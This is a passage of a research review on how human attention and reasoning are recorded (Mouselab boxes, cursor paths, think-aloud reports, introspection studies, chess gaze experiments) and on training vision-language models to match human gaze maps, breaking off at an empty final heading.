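Ryan and colleagues point out that covert attention can improve vision even when no microsaccade occurs. A microsaccade to the left is therefore weak evidence that someone was attending to the left, and the absence of one does not show that their attention stayed where they were looking.

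## Mouse tracking: complete records that can change the process

Researchers can keep people from taking in information covertly, through peripheral vision, by hiding each piece until the person asks for it. Mouselab, a program that decision researchers have used since the 1980s, covers the facts with boxes that open only when the person moves the cursor to them. This gives a nearly complete record of what someone saw before choosing, but the boxes may also change how people choose.

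The term "mouse tracking" also refers to a different method, in which everything stays visible and researchers study the path the cursor takes toward an answer. They use the path to judge whether the person was torn between answers, but they can learn little from it about what the person looked at.

### Information behind boxes

*Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder, 2023) describes the original Mouselab task, in which people choose between gambles laid out in a table. The top row gives the probability of each outcome, and each row below it gives one gamble's payoffs. All the cells start covered, and clicking on one uncovers it temporarily. MouselabWEB, a browser version described in *Monitoring information acquisition processes on the Web*, lets experimenters build the same kind of display into an ordinary web page. Researchers have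 used it to study financial analysts, submarine commanders and shoppers.

The program logs which cells a person opens, in what order, and how long each stays open. Researchers treat viewing time as a measure of attention and the order as a clue to strategy. Someone who opens every payoff of one gamble before moving to the next is probably judging each gamble as a whole. Someone who moves between gambles within a column is probably comparing them on one outcome.

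An unopened box is strong evidence that a person did not use the information in it, while a missing fixation is only weak evidence. *Learning in Interactive Decision-Making* (Zonca, Del Mauro and colleagues, 2025) relied on this in a study of 244 students, who played strategy games against a computer and had to click to see the payoffs. In the easiest games, one move was best whatever the computer did, so players needed only their own payoffs. In harder games, they had to work out the computer's move from its payoffs. A player who never opened the computer's payoffs cannot have worked out its move this way, even if they picked the right move themselves.

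An opened box is weaker evidence, because people can open a box and ignore what is inside. They can also remember a number and think about it while the cursor is somewhere else, so how long a box stays open doesn't measure how long they think about its contents. People can also learn what is in some boxes without opening them, as when a gamble has only two outcomes and seeing one probability reveals the other.

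### Boxes that encourage shortcuts

Studies with Mouselab have repeatedly found that people in a hurry rely on a few facts and ignore the rest. A constructed example shows why the boxes themselves might be responsible. Suppose that someone has to judge which of two cities is larger from four yes-or-no clues, such as whether a city has an airport. When a clue favors one city, it is right 80%, 70%, 65% or 60% of the time, depending on the clue. Söllner, Bröder and Hilbig (2013), in *Deliberation versus automaticity in decision making*, weight each clue by how far its accuracy exceeds chance:

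weight = accuracy − 0.5

If the best clue is present only in city A and the other three only in city B, the totals are

city A: 0.30

city B: 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.45

A person who adds up all the evidence will choose city B. A shortcut called take-the-best starts with the most accurate clue and stops as soon as a clue distinguishes the cities, so it picks city A. When the clues are hidden behind boxes, take-the-best requires opening two boxes, while adding everything up requires opening eight. Someone short of time therefore has a reason to use the shortcut, even if they could combine all eight facts instantly.

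In 1996, Gerald Lohse and Eric Johnson compared Mouselab with an eye tracker, using choices between apartments and between gambles. The two methods gave different results on ten measures, including what people chose. With Mouselab, people took longer to gather information and did so more systematically. This reactivity affected their choices as well as their search.

Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Multiple-Reason Decision Making Based on Automatic Processing*, tested whether hiding information in boxes caused people to use shortcuts. They displayed all the information openly in one experiment and used standard Mouselab under various time limits in another. With the open display, people could combine all the clues, weighted by importance, extremely quickly. A third experiment replicated this with more complex decisions. Because the open and hidden displays were tested in separate experiments,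 the contrast between them is less secure than a comparison within one experiment.

Related work shows more clearly how quickly people can do this. In Glöckner and Betsch's *Modeling option and strategy choices with connectionist networks* (2008), people judged which of two real cities was larger from an open table of three or six clues. Most people's choices fitted a weighted combination of all the clues better than a shortcut, and even with six clues the median decision took less than three seconds. In *Fast and effective*, 26 people chose between job candidates rated on three to five qualities of differing importance. A time limit forced them to answer in about 1.5 seconds, which is too short to open ten boxes one after another, and they were right about 86% of the time.

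Glöckner and Betsch explain this speed with a network model, in which clues and options activate or suppress one another until the network settles. The process resembles perception more than arithmetic. It usually leads to the same choice as adding up the weighted clues, but it takes longer when the clues conflict.

### A small amount of searching

Söllner and colleagues found that the effect appears even when people don't have to open boxes. In their first experiment, 83 students judged the sizes of invented cities from four clues. All the information was visible on every trial, either in a table or as letters scattered over a gray "map". The network model fitted 57% of the students best when they used the table and 22% when they used the map. Most of the rest fitted step-by-step strategies, either take-the-best or adding up the clues one at a time.

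A later experiment changed only the table and gave each version to a different group of 40:

| Display in the experiment by Söllner and colleagues | Network model fits best | Step-by-step adding fits best | Take-the-best fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table with clues always in the same order | 75% | 18% | 8% |
| Rows in a new order on every trial | 38% | 50% | 10% |
| Order also shuffled separately for each city | 35% | 48% | 10% |
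| Map | 35% | 40% | 25% |

Having to find each clue was enough to change the result, and making the search harder had little further effect. Mouselab requires at least this much searching, and people also have to remember what was in each box after it closes.

The percentages are less certain than they look. The network model and step-by-step adding predict the same choices in these experiments, so the classification depends on decision times. The network model predicts slower decisions when the clues conflict, while step-by-step adding predicts equal times. Searching makes decision times noisier, which could hide the slowdown and make people who judge the whole display at once look like step-by-step adders. Söllner and colleagues reply that take-the-best also became more common, which noise alone would not explain. This is a good answer for the map, but when they shuffled the rows of the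 table, the number of people classified as using take-the-best rose only from three to four. More convincingly, they compared decision times on the problems where the models' predictions diverge most and found that noise could not explain most of the differences.

The same problem arises in reasoning tests. Raven's matrices ask people to find the missing piece of a visual pattern, and a mouse-tracking version hides the pattern while the answer options are open. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Critical Eye-Tracking Metrics for Identifying Cognitive Strategies*, warn that this may alter the test. Some people normally look back and forth between the pattern and the options to eliminate wrong answers. If the pattern disappears each time they check an option, they have to hold it in memory, and they may instead work out the whole answer before looking at the options.

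### When searching is part of the task

A comparison between two Mouselab tasks can still be valid despite reactivity if the boxes affect both tasks in roughly the same way. When people choose between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one, they usually choose the likely one, yet they often put a higher price on the unlikely one. Two Mouselab studies had found that people spent a larger share of their time on the probabilities when choosing than when naming a price. Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, repeated the comparison with an eye tracker, partly because they worried about the effort that Mouselab demands. The 24 people they analyzed also looked more at probabilities when choosing and more at amounts when naming a price.

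Hiding information is also realistic when people have to look for it in everyday life. A shopper may need to turn over a package or open another web page to learn a product's carbon footprint, and many don't bother. Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues (2026), in *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure*, studied this kind of choice with 1,451 Americans. On each trial, people chose between two options that differed in how much money they would get and how much carbon dioxide would be emitted. The emissions were real, because the team traded certificates that polluters need in order to emit. Each of the four numbers was hidden behind a box that opened only while the cursor was over it.

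Democrats spent relatively more time than Republicans on the carbon boxes, and their odds of choosing the lower-emission option were about twice as high. To keep the layout from producing this result, the team had people start every trial by clicking at the center, the same distance from each box, and put the carbon figures on top for some people and at the bottom for others. These precautions matter because 77% of first looks in Kim and colleagues' experiment went to whichever number was on top.

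The time measure shows who sought out the carbon figures, which was the study's purpose, but not how much weight they gave those figures. Someone who finds kilograms of carbon dioxide hard to interpret may keep the box open longer and still choose the money. Measuring how the carbon figures affect choice requires comparing choices as the figures vary.

Mouselab is much less suitable for studying what people do with things they can see at a glance. Gaze-contingent displays can have a similar problem, as the experiment with the hidden snacks showed.

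### Paying to plan

Mouselab-MDP extends the method from single choices to planning. An MDP (Markov decision process) is a mathematical description of a problem in which each move affects which moves and rewards are available later. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) had people move a spider from the center of a web to its edge in three steps, gaining or losing money at each stop. The amounts were hidden, but people could pay $1 to reveal any one of them by clicking on its stop. The largest possible gain or loss rose from $4 at the first stop to $8 at the second and $48 at the last.

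The best strategy is to check the final stops first, one by one, and, on finding a reward of $48, go straight there without checking anything on the way. People who practiced without feedback began with the final stops on 66% of test trials.

The method treats each click as a stand-in for a mental step, such as imagining where a route leads. Whether it reveals how people already plan is doubtful, because the fee helps to determine which steps are worth taking. Suppose that someone has to choose between two stops, each equally likely to hold −4, −2, +2 or +4, and can check only one. With no check, the average reward is 0. After a check, the person takes that stop if it is positive, which happens half the time and yields 3 on average, and otherwise takes the other stop, which yields 0 on average:

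value of checking = ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 − fee = 1.5 − fee

With a fee of $1, checking is worth 50 cents. With a fee of $2, it loses 50 cents, so a sensible person would stop clicking. For two final stops, the same calculation gives $18 minus the fee, so a check would be worthwhile at either price. The experimenters can therefore change which steps appear in the record by changing the fee. Ordinary planning takes effort and time, and nobody knows whether these are the same for every step, as a flat fee is. Imagining a consequence also gives an uncertain impression rather than an exact number.

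Callaway and colleagues' main experiments show that the clicks are at least closely tied to performance. After each poor click, their tutoring program made people wait and highlighted what they should have clicked. In a later test without feedback, the tutored group began at the far end on 98% of trials. They scored 94 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (the best possible), compared with 77 for people who had practiced without feedback and 74 for people who had received feedback only on their moves. The advantage carried over to a longer flight-planning task, even a day later.

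Correcting the steps, a human version of process supervision, worked where correcting the moves did not. But the team had the unusual advantage of a task simple enough that they could calculate the value of every possible click. The flight-planning task also charged for information, so people may have learned to buy it more effectively without getting better at planning in their heads.

A more direct test would display all the rewards and let people plan without clicking. Experimenters could then change a reward that people usually leave covered in the clicking version and see whether this affected the route people chose or how long they took. If it did, people would be planning with information that the click record leaves out. Until someone shows otherwise, Mouselab-MDP is best treated as a good record of how people plan when they have to pay to reveal each reward.

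Even a complete list of clicks needs interpretation. Skirzyński and colleagues report that an earlier team went through people's click sequences by hand and came up with 79 planning strategies. Software then estimated which of the 79 a person was probably using on each trial. Skirzyński's team automated the search for strategies. Their program produced four descriptions that were about as understandable as the handwritten ones and covered about half of the relevant cases.

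### The path of the cursor

In cursor-trajectory studies, people see all the options at once and move the cursor from the bottom of the screen to an answer in one of the top corners. In 2005, Michael Spivey, Marc Grosjean and Günther Knoblich had people listen to instructions to click on one of two pictures. When people heard "candle", the cursor's average path bent further toward the wrong picture if it showed candy than if it showed something whose name sounded nothing like "candle". "Candle" and "candy" begin with the same sounds, so for a moment either could be right.

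Spivey's team concluded that people considered both words at once and settled on one gradually, and that the hand started moving before they had finished deciding. If so, the path contains information that the final click does not. But a curved average can also come from people who never moved in a curve. In the constructed example below, the correct answer is on the right. The numbers show the cursor's distance to the right of center as a percentage of the distance to the answer, so a negative number means the cursor is on the wrong side. On seven trials the person goes straight to the answer, and on three they head for the wrong answer and suddenly turn back.

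| Path | Start | 25% of the time | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (seven trials) | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Early reversal (one trial) | 0 | −25 | 17 | 58 | 100 |
| Middle reversal (one trial) | 0 | −25 | −50 | 25 | 100 |
| Late reversal (one trial) | 0 | −25 | −50 | −75 | 100 |
| Average of all ten | 0 | 10 | 27 | 53 | 100 |

The person felt no pull toward the wrong answer on seven of the ten trials and changed their mind on the other three. The average path is a smooth curve that never crosses to the wrong side, and no single trial looks like it. It suggests a mild, continuous pull toward the wrong answer on every trial. Ten gently curved paths could produce exactly the same average.

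Researchers have to examine individual trials to tell these apart. Spivey's team checked whether the amount of curvature fell into two clusters, as it should if some paths were straight and others reversed, and found no sign of this. That supports their interpretation, but the check can miss reversals that are rare or that happen at different points along the path. A model trained to imitate the average path may learn a movement that people never make.

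The setup also affects the paths. If the pictures appear before people have to move, people can decide with the cursor still and then move straight to the answer, leaving no trace of any conflict. Some experimenters therefore show the pictures only once the cursor is moving. Stefan Scherbaum and Pascal Kieslich compared the two start rules in 2018 and found that people moved more consistently when they had to start moving before the pictures appeared. That rule may also make people commit to a direction before they are ready, causing reversals that would not otherwise occur.

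Kieslich and colleagues later varied the start rule, the cursor speed and the way people registered their answers in a task where people sorted animals into categories. The cursor's path tends to bend toward the wrong category when the animal is unusual, such as a whale, which is a mammal but looks like a fish. The size of this effect and the mix of straight, curved and reversing paths depended on the setup. A difference in curvature between two conditions of one experiment is therefore better evidence than the amount of curvature in either. Pooling paths from computers with different mouse settings could also make the effects of those settings look like differences in thought.

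### How far the cursor is from the eyes

Websites can record cursor positions from millions of people without an eye tracker, but the cursor is an imprecise guide to where people are looking. In a 2012 study, Jeff Huang, Ryen White and Georg Buscher recorded gaze and cursor positions while 36 people searched the web. The cursor was typically well over 100 pixels, or several lines of text, from the point of gaze, and it tended to trail behind the eyes. The two were closest when people were about to click and farther apart when the cursor was idle, which may happen when someone leaves it in a margin while reading half a page.

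The cursor is thus a reasonable guide to gaze just before a click and a poor one during reading. Even when it follows gaze closely, it has the same limits as gaze. In some studies, people click on purpose to mark or uncover part of a picture, and some teams use the resulting click maps to train image models. Deliberate clicks avoid the problem of the idle cursor, but the clicking may change the task.

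## Thinking aloud: what spoken reports capture and leave out

Eye and cursor records show what people do but not what they are trying to do. Asking people to say what they are thinking can reveal their aims, but they can only report what they are aware of. A study of chess experts found that what players said did not match where they looked.

### Looking for a better move

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, asked chess experts to find the shortest way for White to win from a given position. One solution was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that all good players know, and the other was less familiar but took only three moves. In a second version of the position, one black bishop was on a different square, where it prevented the smothered mate and left only the three-move win.

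The players were Candidate Masters, three standard deviations above the average rating. None of those who saw the first board found the three-move win, and all of those who saw the second board did. The players with the first board said that they had spotted the smothered mate and were looking for something shorter. But their eyes kept returning to squares that mattered only for the smothered mate, and spent little time on squares that mattered only for the shorter win. (Both wins begin with the same queen move, so the team counted only squares that belonged to one of them.)

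Bilalić and McLeod (2014) report in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* that this group had only five players. When the researchers told players that the quick win had been there all along, one refused to believe it: "I would have noticed such a simple solution."

The same team had measured the effect across skill levels in *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008). Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, give the share of players who found the three-move win:

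| Players (standard deviations above average) | Both wins possible | Only the three-move win possible |
|---|---|---|
| International Masters (5) | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (4) | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters (3) | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (2) | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B (1) | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C (0) | Not tested | 0% |

When the board contained a familiar solution, experts performed at about the level of players three standard deviations weaker, to whom they would almost never lose a game. The familiar solution kept distracting them even after it stopped working. Experts who had just failed on the first board took 78 seconds to solve the second, while comparable experts who had not seen the first board took 37.

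The players' reports were probably true. They had found the smothered mate first, and there is no reason to doubt that they wanted a shorter win. But the gaze record shows that their search had hardly moved on from the smothered mate, which they didn't know and so couldn't report. Gaze would be weak evidence alone, because a player can look at one part of the board while imagining moves in another, and chess experts recognize patterns well in peripheral vision. The strongest evidence that the familiar solution got in the way is that players found the shorter win once the bishop ruled the familiar one out.

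Speech can also explain an ambiguous gaze record. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, had 17 experts and 17 novices choose White's best move in several positions. In one position, a familiar move in a corner of the board was good but not the best. Eight players in each group chose it, and they kept looking at that corner. The nine experts who chose the best move gradually looked away. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it.

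In interviews afterward, most players said they had considered the familiar move first. This fits the gaze record, in which experts first looked at the corner after 0.4 seconds on average and novices after 0.7. Of the players who chose the familiar move, two experts and four novices had not ruled out that it led to checkmate. It didn't, and gaze alone could not have revealed their mistake. Some of the experts who chose the best move also described planning how it would help their attack in the corner, which would explain why they kept glancing back there. A researcher who measured only total looking time could mistake these glances for an inability to stop thinking about the familiar move. However, the interviewers showed players the board with the corner outlined, which may have led some players to reconstruct their thoughts rather than remember them.

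### Reporting a thought and explaining a choice

Psychologists have argued for decades about how far to trust such reports. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People may fail to notice what influenced them, fail to notice their own response to it, or notice both without realizing that one affected the other. When asked to explain themselves, they rely on theories about what would plausibly cause such behavior, so their explanations are right only when those theories happen to be right.

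In the best-known example, shoppers judged the quality of clothes laid out in a row. With stockings, they chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, although all the pairs were identical. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned position, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

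These shoppers were wrong about what caused their choice, but they may have reported their thoughts accurately. If someone examines the pairs from left to right and the last one seems softest, "it felt softest" accurately reports that impression, even if the pair's position created it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking experiment, similarly argues that skeptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal.

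Nisbett and Wilson's paper became one of the most cited in the study of consciousness, but no experimental program had carried on its work, as Johansson, Hall and colleagues noted in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006). Johansson and Hall had developed a stricter test, in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. On some trials, the experimenters secretly handed them the face they had rejected. People often failed to notice the swap and explained why they preferred the face they had been handed. Those explanations cannot accurately describe how they chose, because they had chosen the other face.

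K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended spoken reports by separating thinking aloud from explaining. In their theory, people who think aloud say whatever is in short-term memory, the small store of information they are currently attending to. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, contrast this with describing or explaining one's thinking. They distinguish three levels of verbalization:

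- **Level 1:** People say thoughts that are already in words, such as "seven eights are 56" during mental arithmetic.
- **Level 2:** People put other thoughts into words, such as a mental picture of where a chess piece will land. This takes extra time but shouldn't change the order of the thoughts.
- **Level 3:** People explain their thoughts or look for particular kinds of information to report. This makes them attend to things they would otherwise have ignored, so it can change how they do the task.

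Nisbett and Wilson disagree with Ericsson and Simon less than it seems. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had to explain a choice after making it, which Ericsson and Simon class as Level 3 verbalization, and they never claimed that such explanations were reliable. Their theory also doesn't imply that people can report everything that affects them. An item's position could influence a shopper without ever entering short-term memory, and the shopper would then not mention it when thinking aloud.

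Spoken reports therefore raise three separate questions: whether speaking changes the thought process, whether the reports are true, and whether they are complete. The chess players' reports seem to have been true but incomplete. A report can also be true and complete even if the thought process would have gone differently in silence.

### What talking does to the task

In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 studies that compared people who talked during a task with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud made people slower but had no detectable effect on how well they did. Asking people to describe or explain their thinking did affect performance, usually improving it, as Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts. (Ericsson was testing his own theory, though the data came from many laboratories.)

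Thinking aloud can affect performance in particular tasks even when its average effect is close to zero. Radiologists who talked through their search of chest X-rays made fewer errors of one kind. Loesche, Goslin and Bugmann (2018), in *Paving the Way to Eureka*, cite evidence that talking can interfere with insight problems, in which the answer tends to come suddenly. They also cite a study in which talking had no effect on how many ideas people produced or how novel the ideas were. They decided against thinking aloud for their own study of creative problem solving because they thought it would change the process even if it didn't change the answers. Instead, they used blurred pictures that became clear under the cursor.

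In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured reactivity in what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment so far. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24 using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Another 60 people played without being asked to talk. Everyone had ten problems and up to three minutes for each.

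People who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems that both groups attempted, and the control group solved 53%. If talking made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time, so this experiment can't settle whether talking hurts accuracy. Talking did slow people down, from an average of 117.7 seconds to 125.1.

Thinking aloud didn't seem to change which problems were hard. The team compared solution rates problem by problem, using random samples of the same size. The correlation was 0.83 between two samples of people thinking aloud and 0.79 between a think-aloud sample and the control group, a difference well within what chance would produce.

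This is reassuring, but people can find the same problems hard while working through them differently. The control group left no spoken steps to compare, a problem for any test of this kind. Recording something else in both groups, such as gaze, could help show whether talking changes the steps.

In 1,240 of the 6,400 think-aloud trials (19%), people also said nothing relevant. This happened even though software listened for speech and prompted anyone who was too quiet, and people who admitted to saying little of what they were thinking got another reminder after the problem. The team removed these trials and 213 others, leaving 4,947 trials from 541 people.

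People may stay silent during a trial because they see the answer immediately and have nothing to say, or because they are struggling and find it too hard to talk and calculate at once. Removing these trials could make the recorded reasoning look more deliberate than people's reasoning usually is. It could also have biased the accuracy comparison with the control group, which the team could not filter in the same way because it had no transcripts from that group.

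### Turning speech into a search graph

To analyze thousands of recordings, Wurgaft and colleagues turned each one into a search graph, a diagram of the steps a person considered. Speech-recognition software transcribed the recording, and a language model wrote a short program that built the graph. Each point is a set of numbers still available, and each line is an operation that leads from one set to another. If someone works backward from 24, the graph records this as a subgoal.

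In a constructed example, a person starts with 1, 3, 4 and 6:

| What happens | What the graph contains |
|---|---|
| The person says, "Six times four is 24, but I still have the one and the three" | A step from {1, 3, 4, 6} to {1, 3, 24} |
| The person says, "I've got a three, so can I make an eight?" | A subgoal, {3, 8}, linked back from 24 |
| The person says, "There has to be some division here" | Nothing, because no numbers are involved |
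| The person thinks of 3 ÷ 4 without saying so | Nothing |

The only solution is 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4), so the graph leaves out the two thoughts that come closest to it.

This coding assumes that people solve the problem by searching through sets of numbers one operation at a time. This assumption suits the game, but the graph makes any other kind of thinking look like a search or leaves it out. Treating the graph as a full record also assumes that people considered only the operations they mentioned.

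Two of the researchers coded 50 trials by hand to check the software. They agreed with each other more than with any of the seven language models they tested, although the best models came fairly close. The two researchers took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes for the 50 trials. At that pace, the full set would take 816 hours. The model they chose, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took less than two hours and cost $74.

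The language model's input also included the answer the person had typed. The model could therefore have filled in steps the person never said, making the speech look more complete than it was. The human coders had the same information, so their agreement with the model doesn't rule this out.

The graphs still show regularities. People returned to the same sequences of two or three operations much more often than a program that chose legal moves at random. They also had trouble with division, solving only 20% of the problems that required it, compared with 59% of the rest. Among people who failed a problem that required division, 47% had no division in their graph.

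Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that people often fail because they never consider division. The low success rate supports this, but the 47% may include people who thought about dividing and rejected it without saying so. Giving some players a hint to try division would help test this, since the hint should improve their results most if they had not already thought of dividing.

The results on working backward are less certain. People who set one subgoal solved 65% of problems, compared with 53% for those who set none. But this pattern weakened or disappeared when the team used graphs from two other language models, which made more coding errors.

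### Knowing what mattered in a choice

The stocking experiment tested whether people knew about an influence they had no reason to think about. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked whether people know how much weight they give to things they deliberately compare. In two of their studies, people made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes. Each home had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. A third study used movies, and people had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

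The researchers varied the attributes from one choice to the next and estimated how much each one affected people's choices. In the standard model, people add up the weighted attributes, as with the clues about city size. The researchers also fitted models of three common shortcuts: using a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute considered, and noting only which home is better on each attribute. Afterward, people reported how much weight they had given each attribute and which shortcuts they had used.

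The correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the studies of homes and 0.57 for movies. About half of the people in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% described their method correctly, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

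If Nisbett and Wilson are right that people explain themselves with general theories, an informed outsider should explain their choices about as well as they do. Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer to work out the weights. The observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower than the participants' for homes and 0.25 lower for movies. People therefore knew something about their choices that observers couldn't work out from the same evidence, though this may have included memories of past choices as well as direct awareness of the current ones.

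The accuracy surprised specialists. When the team described the study of homes to 147 decision researchers, the researchers predicted an average correlation of 0.44, though they were about right on how many participants would describe their own method correctly.

The task did make self-knowledge easier. The attributes appeared as a labeled list, and people were instructed to pay attention to how they were choosing. Nobody had to report on an influence outside the list, such as an option's position on the screen. The results therefore don't contradict the stocking experiment, because a person could know how much they care about a large kitchen without knowing that they favor whichever home is on the right.

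People's accuracy also varied from near perfect to worse than chance, and those who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate. Farber (2026), in a student thesis on food choice, reports much less self-knowledge. Only 12.9% of 471 people gave the top rank to the attribute that their choices indicated was most important, compared with the 11% expected from guessing among nine attributes. But each person made only 27 choices, too few to estimate nine weights reliably. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed that they needed many.

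### Remembering where the eyes went

Researchers can check some reports against another trace. In *Subjective report of eye fixations during serial search*, Marti, Bayet and Dehaene (2015) had people look for a red T among green T's and L's of both colors. After each search, the same letters reappeared and people clicked on every place they thought they had fixated. The analysis covered 11 people.

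About 55% of participants' fixations were close to a click, compared with 22% when the researchers matched the clicks to a different search at random. This gap overstates what people remembered. Each set of letters appeared twice, and clicks from one search matched 53% of the fixations from the other search of the same letters. People may have known roughly where they would look in such a display without remembering where they had just looked. The people who viewed scenes in the experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe also had difficulty remembering where they had looked.

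The order of the clicks is better evidence of memory. On trials with enough matches to compare, the order of the clicks had a correlation of 0.63 with the order of the fixations, but only 0.11 with the order of the fixations from the other search of the same letters. People therefore remembered something about the particular search they had just made.

What people remembered seems to have matched their search plan more closely than their actual eye movements. The fixations they left out landed on red letters less often than the ones they reported, and tended to come with abrupt changes of direction, as if something had briefly drawn their eyes away. People also missed more fixations in longer searches, but even in searches with three or fewer fixations, they missed 42%.

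About 31% of the clicks matched no fixation. Marti and colleagues suggest that many of these marked places people had attended to covertly, though they could also be inventions. Searches took about 137 milliseconds longer for each of these clicks, and the fixations just before or after them in the sequence lasted 206 milliseconds instead of 182. That fits a person keeping their eyes still while attending to another letter. If so, people were correctly reporting where they had attended, even though their eyes had not moved there.

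However, a difficult search could also produce both longer fixations and more mistaken clicks. Letter probes like those of Li and colleagues could help tell these explanations apart.

Having to report fixations also changed the search a little. People were 145 milliseconds slower and looked at red letters slightly more often, but the number and duration of fixations did not reliably change.

### Choosing between models of a choice

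An incomplete report can still help researchers decide between theories that predict the same choices. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* with 72 people who thought aloud while making 19 choices between gambles. A language model read some of a person's data and wrote small programs that might explain how that person chose. Software scored each program on ten choices the model had not seen, and the model then tried to improve on the best one. In one condition the model read only the person's choices, and in the other it also read what they had said.

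The researchers compared the programs using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), on which lower scores are better:

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

In the score, L is the probability the program gives to the person's actual choices, n is the number of choices, and k is the number of adjustable settings. The score penalizes needless complexity. Adding speech significantly improved the average score and produced a better program for 59.7% of people. The search for better programs used the same choices that were scored, so the improvement might be smaller on new choices.

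Transcripts of people's spoken thoughts also changed which type of program was best. Some programs work out an overall value for each gamble before comparing them, some compare the gambles more directly, and others apply if-then rules. For 69.4% of people, the best program was of a different type when the language model was given the transcripts. The most common change was from direct comparison to working out overall values.

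Speech helped to separate explanations that choices alone could not, which is the benefit Mineault, Griffiths and Escola hope for from behavioral traces. But the 69.4% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two searches based on choices alone would end in different families. With so few choices per person, that could happen often. Better predictions also don't prove that a program works the way the person does. Someone who says "I hate losing money" helps the language model predict their next choice, even if that thought didn't cause their last one.

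## Training on maps of where people look or click

Speech has to be transcribed and coded before a model can learn from it, but fixations are already recorded as positions on a picture. The simplest way to train on them is to turn them into a map of where the person looked, then penalize the model when a map of how heavily it weights each part of the picture differs. This discards the order of the fixations, and it works only as well as each map represents what the person or the model used.

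### Turning fixations into a penalty

In *ChartGaze*, Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 32 students as they answered yes-or-no questions about charts, and produced 4,638 gaze maps. To make each map, they added up how long the eyes rested on each pixel, compressed the scale so that long fixations would not dominate, and blurred the result over about one degree of visual angle.

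The model's map came from its attention weights. A vision-language model divides a picture into patches. As it processes each word, it gives every patch a weight that sets how much of that patch's information enters the next step of the calculation. (This "attention" shares a name with human attention but is just a set of numbers.) The model does this many times in parallel and again in each successive layer. Salamatian's team averaged the weights over the words, the parallel copies and the first several layers to get a single map. They then trained the model to reduce

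total loss = task loss + λ × map mismatch

The task loss measures how badly the model predicts the right answer, the map mismatch measures how far its map is from the person's, and λ sets how much the mismatch counts. ChartGaze used a λ of 1 and calculated the mismatch as

map mismatch = (1/N) Σ wᵢ(Gᵢ − Aᵢ)², with wᵢ = 1/(1.1 − Gᵢ)

N is the number of pixels, and Gᵢ and Aᵢ are the values of the gaze map and the attention map at pixel i. If the gaze map is scaled so that the most-fixated place scores 1, wᵢ is 10 at that place and about 0.9 where nobody looked. An error at the most-fixated place therefore counts 11 times as much as an error where nobody looked. The model needs gaze data only during training.

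### How the penalty can discourage useful evidence

Suppose that a chart question asks whether the 2020 bar is taller than the 2019 bar. In this constructed example, a person looks at the 2020 bar, sees from the corner of their eye that the 2019 bar is shorter, and checks the year labels. Each column of numbers shows how one observer divides its looking time or attention:

| Region | Did the person use it? | Person's gaze | Model 1 | Model 2 |
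|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 bar | Yes | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2019 bar | Yes, peripherally | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Year labels | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Logo | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the mismatch is just the sum of the squared differences, it is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 for Model 1 and zero for Model 2. Suppose for now that a model uses only the regions it gives weight to. Model 1 can compare the bars and has a task loss of, say, 0.10. Model 2 has to guess, which on a yes-or-no question gives a task loss of 0.69:

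Model 1: 0.10 + 0.32λ

Model 2: 0.69

With a λ of 1, Model 1 still has the lower total, 0.42. With a λ of 2, its total is 0.74, so training would favor the model that guesses. The switch happens at a λ of about 1.84. Even below that value, moving attention off the 2019 bar lowers Model 1's total until the added error in its answers outweighs the better match.

Gaze maps can also mislead a model when people look at something without using it. A map from the radiologists who looked at the gorilla but missed it would teach the model to give weight to something they apparently hadn't used.

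A wider blur would cover more of what people see peripherally, but also more of what they ignore. When Salamatian's team doubled the blur for their smallest model, the correlation between its map and the gaze maps rose from 0.39 to 0.49, though broad maps may be easier to match. The model's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.5%, below the 62.6% it reached without gaze maps. According to the team, such broad maps teach the model to spread its attention over too much of the chart.

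### What a model's attention map leaves out

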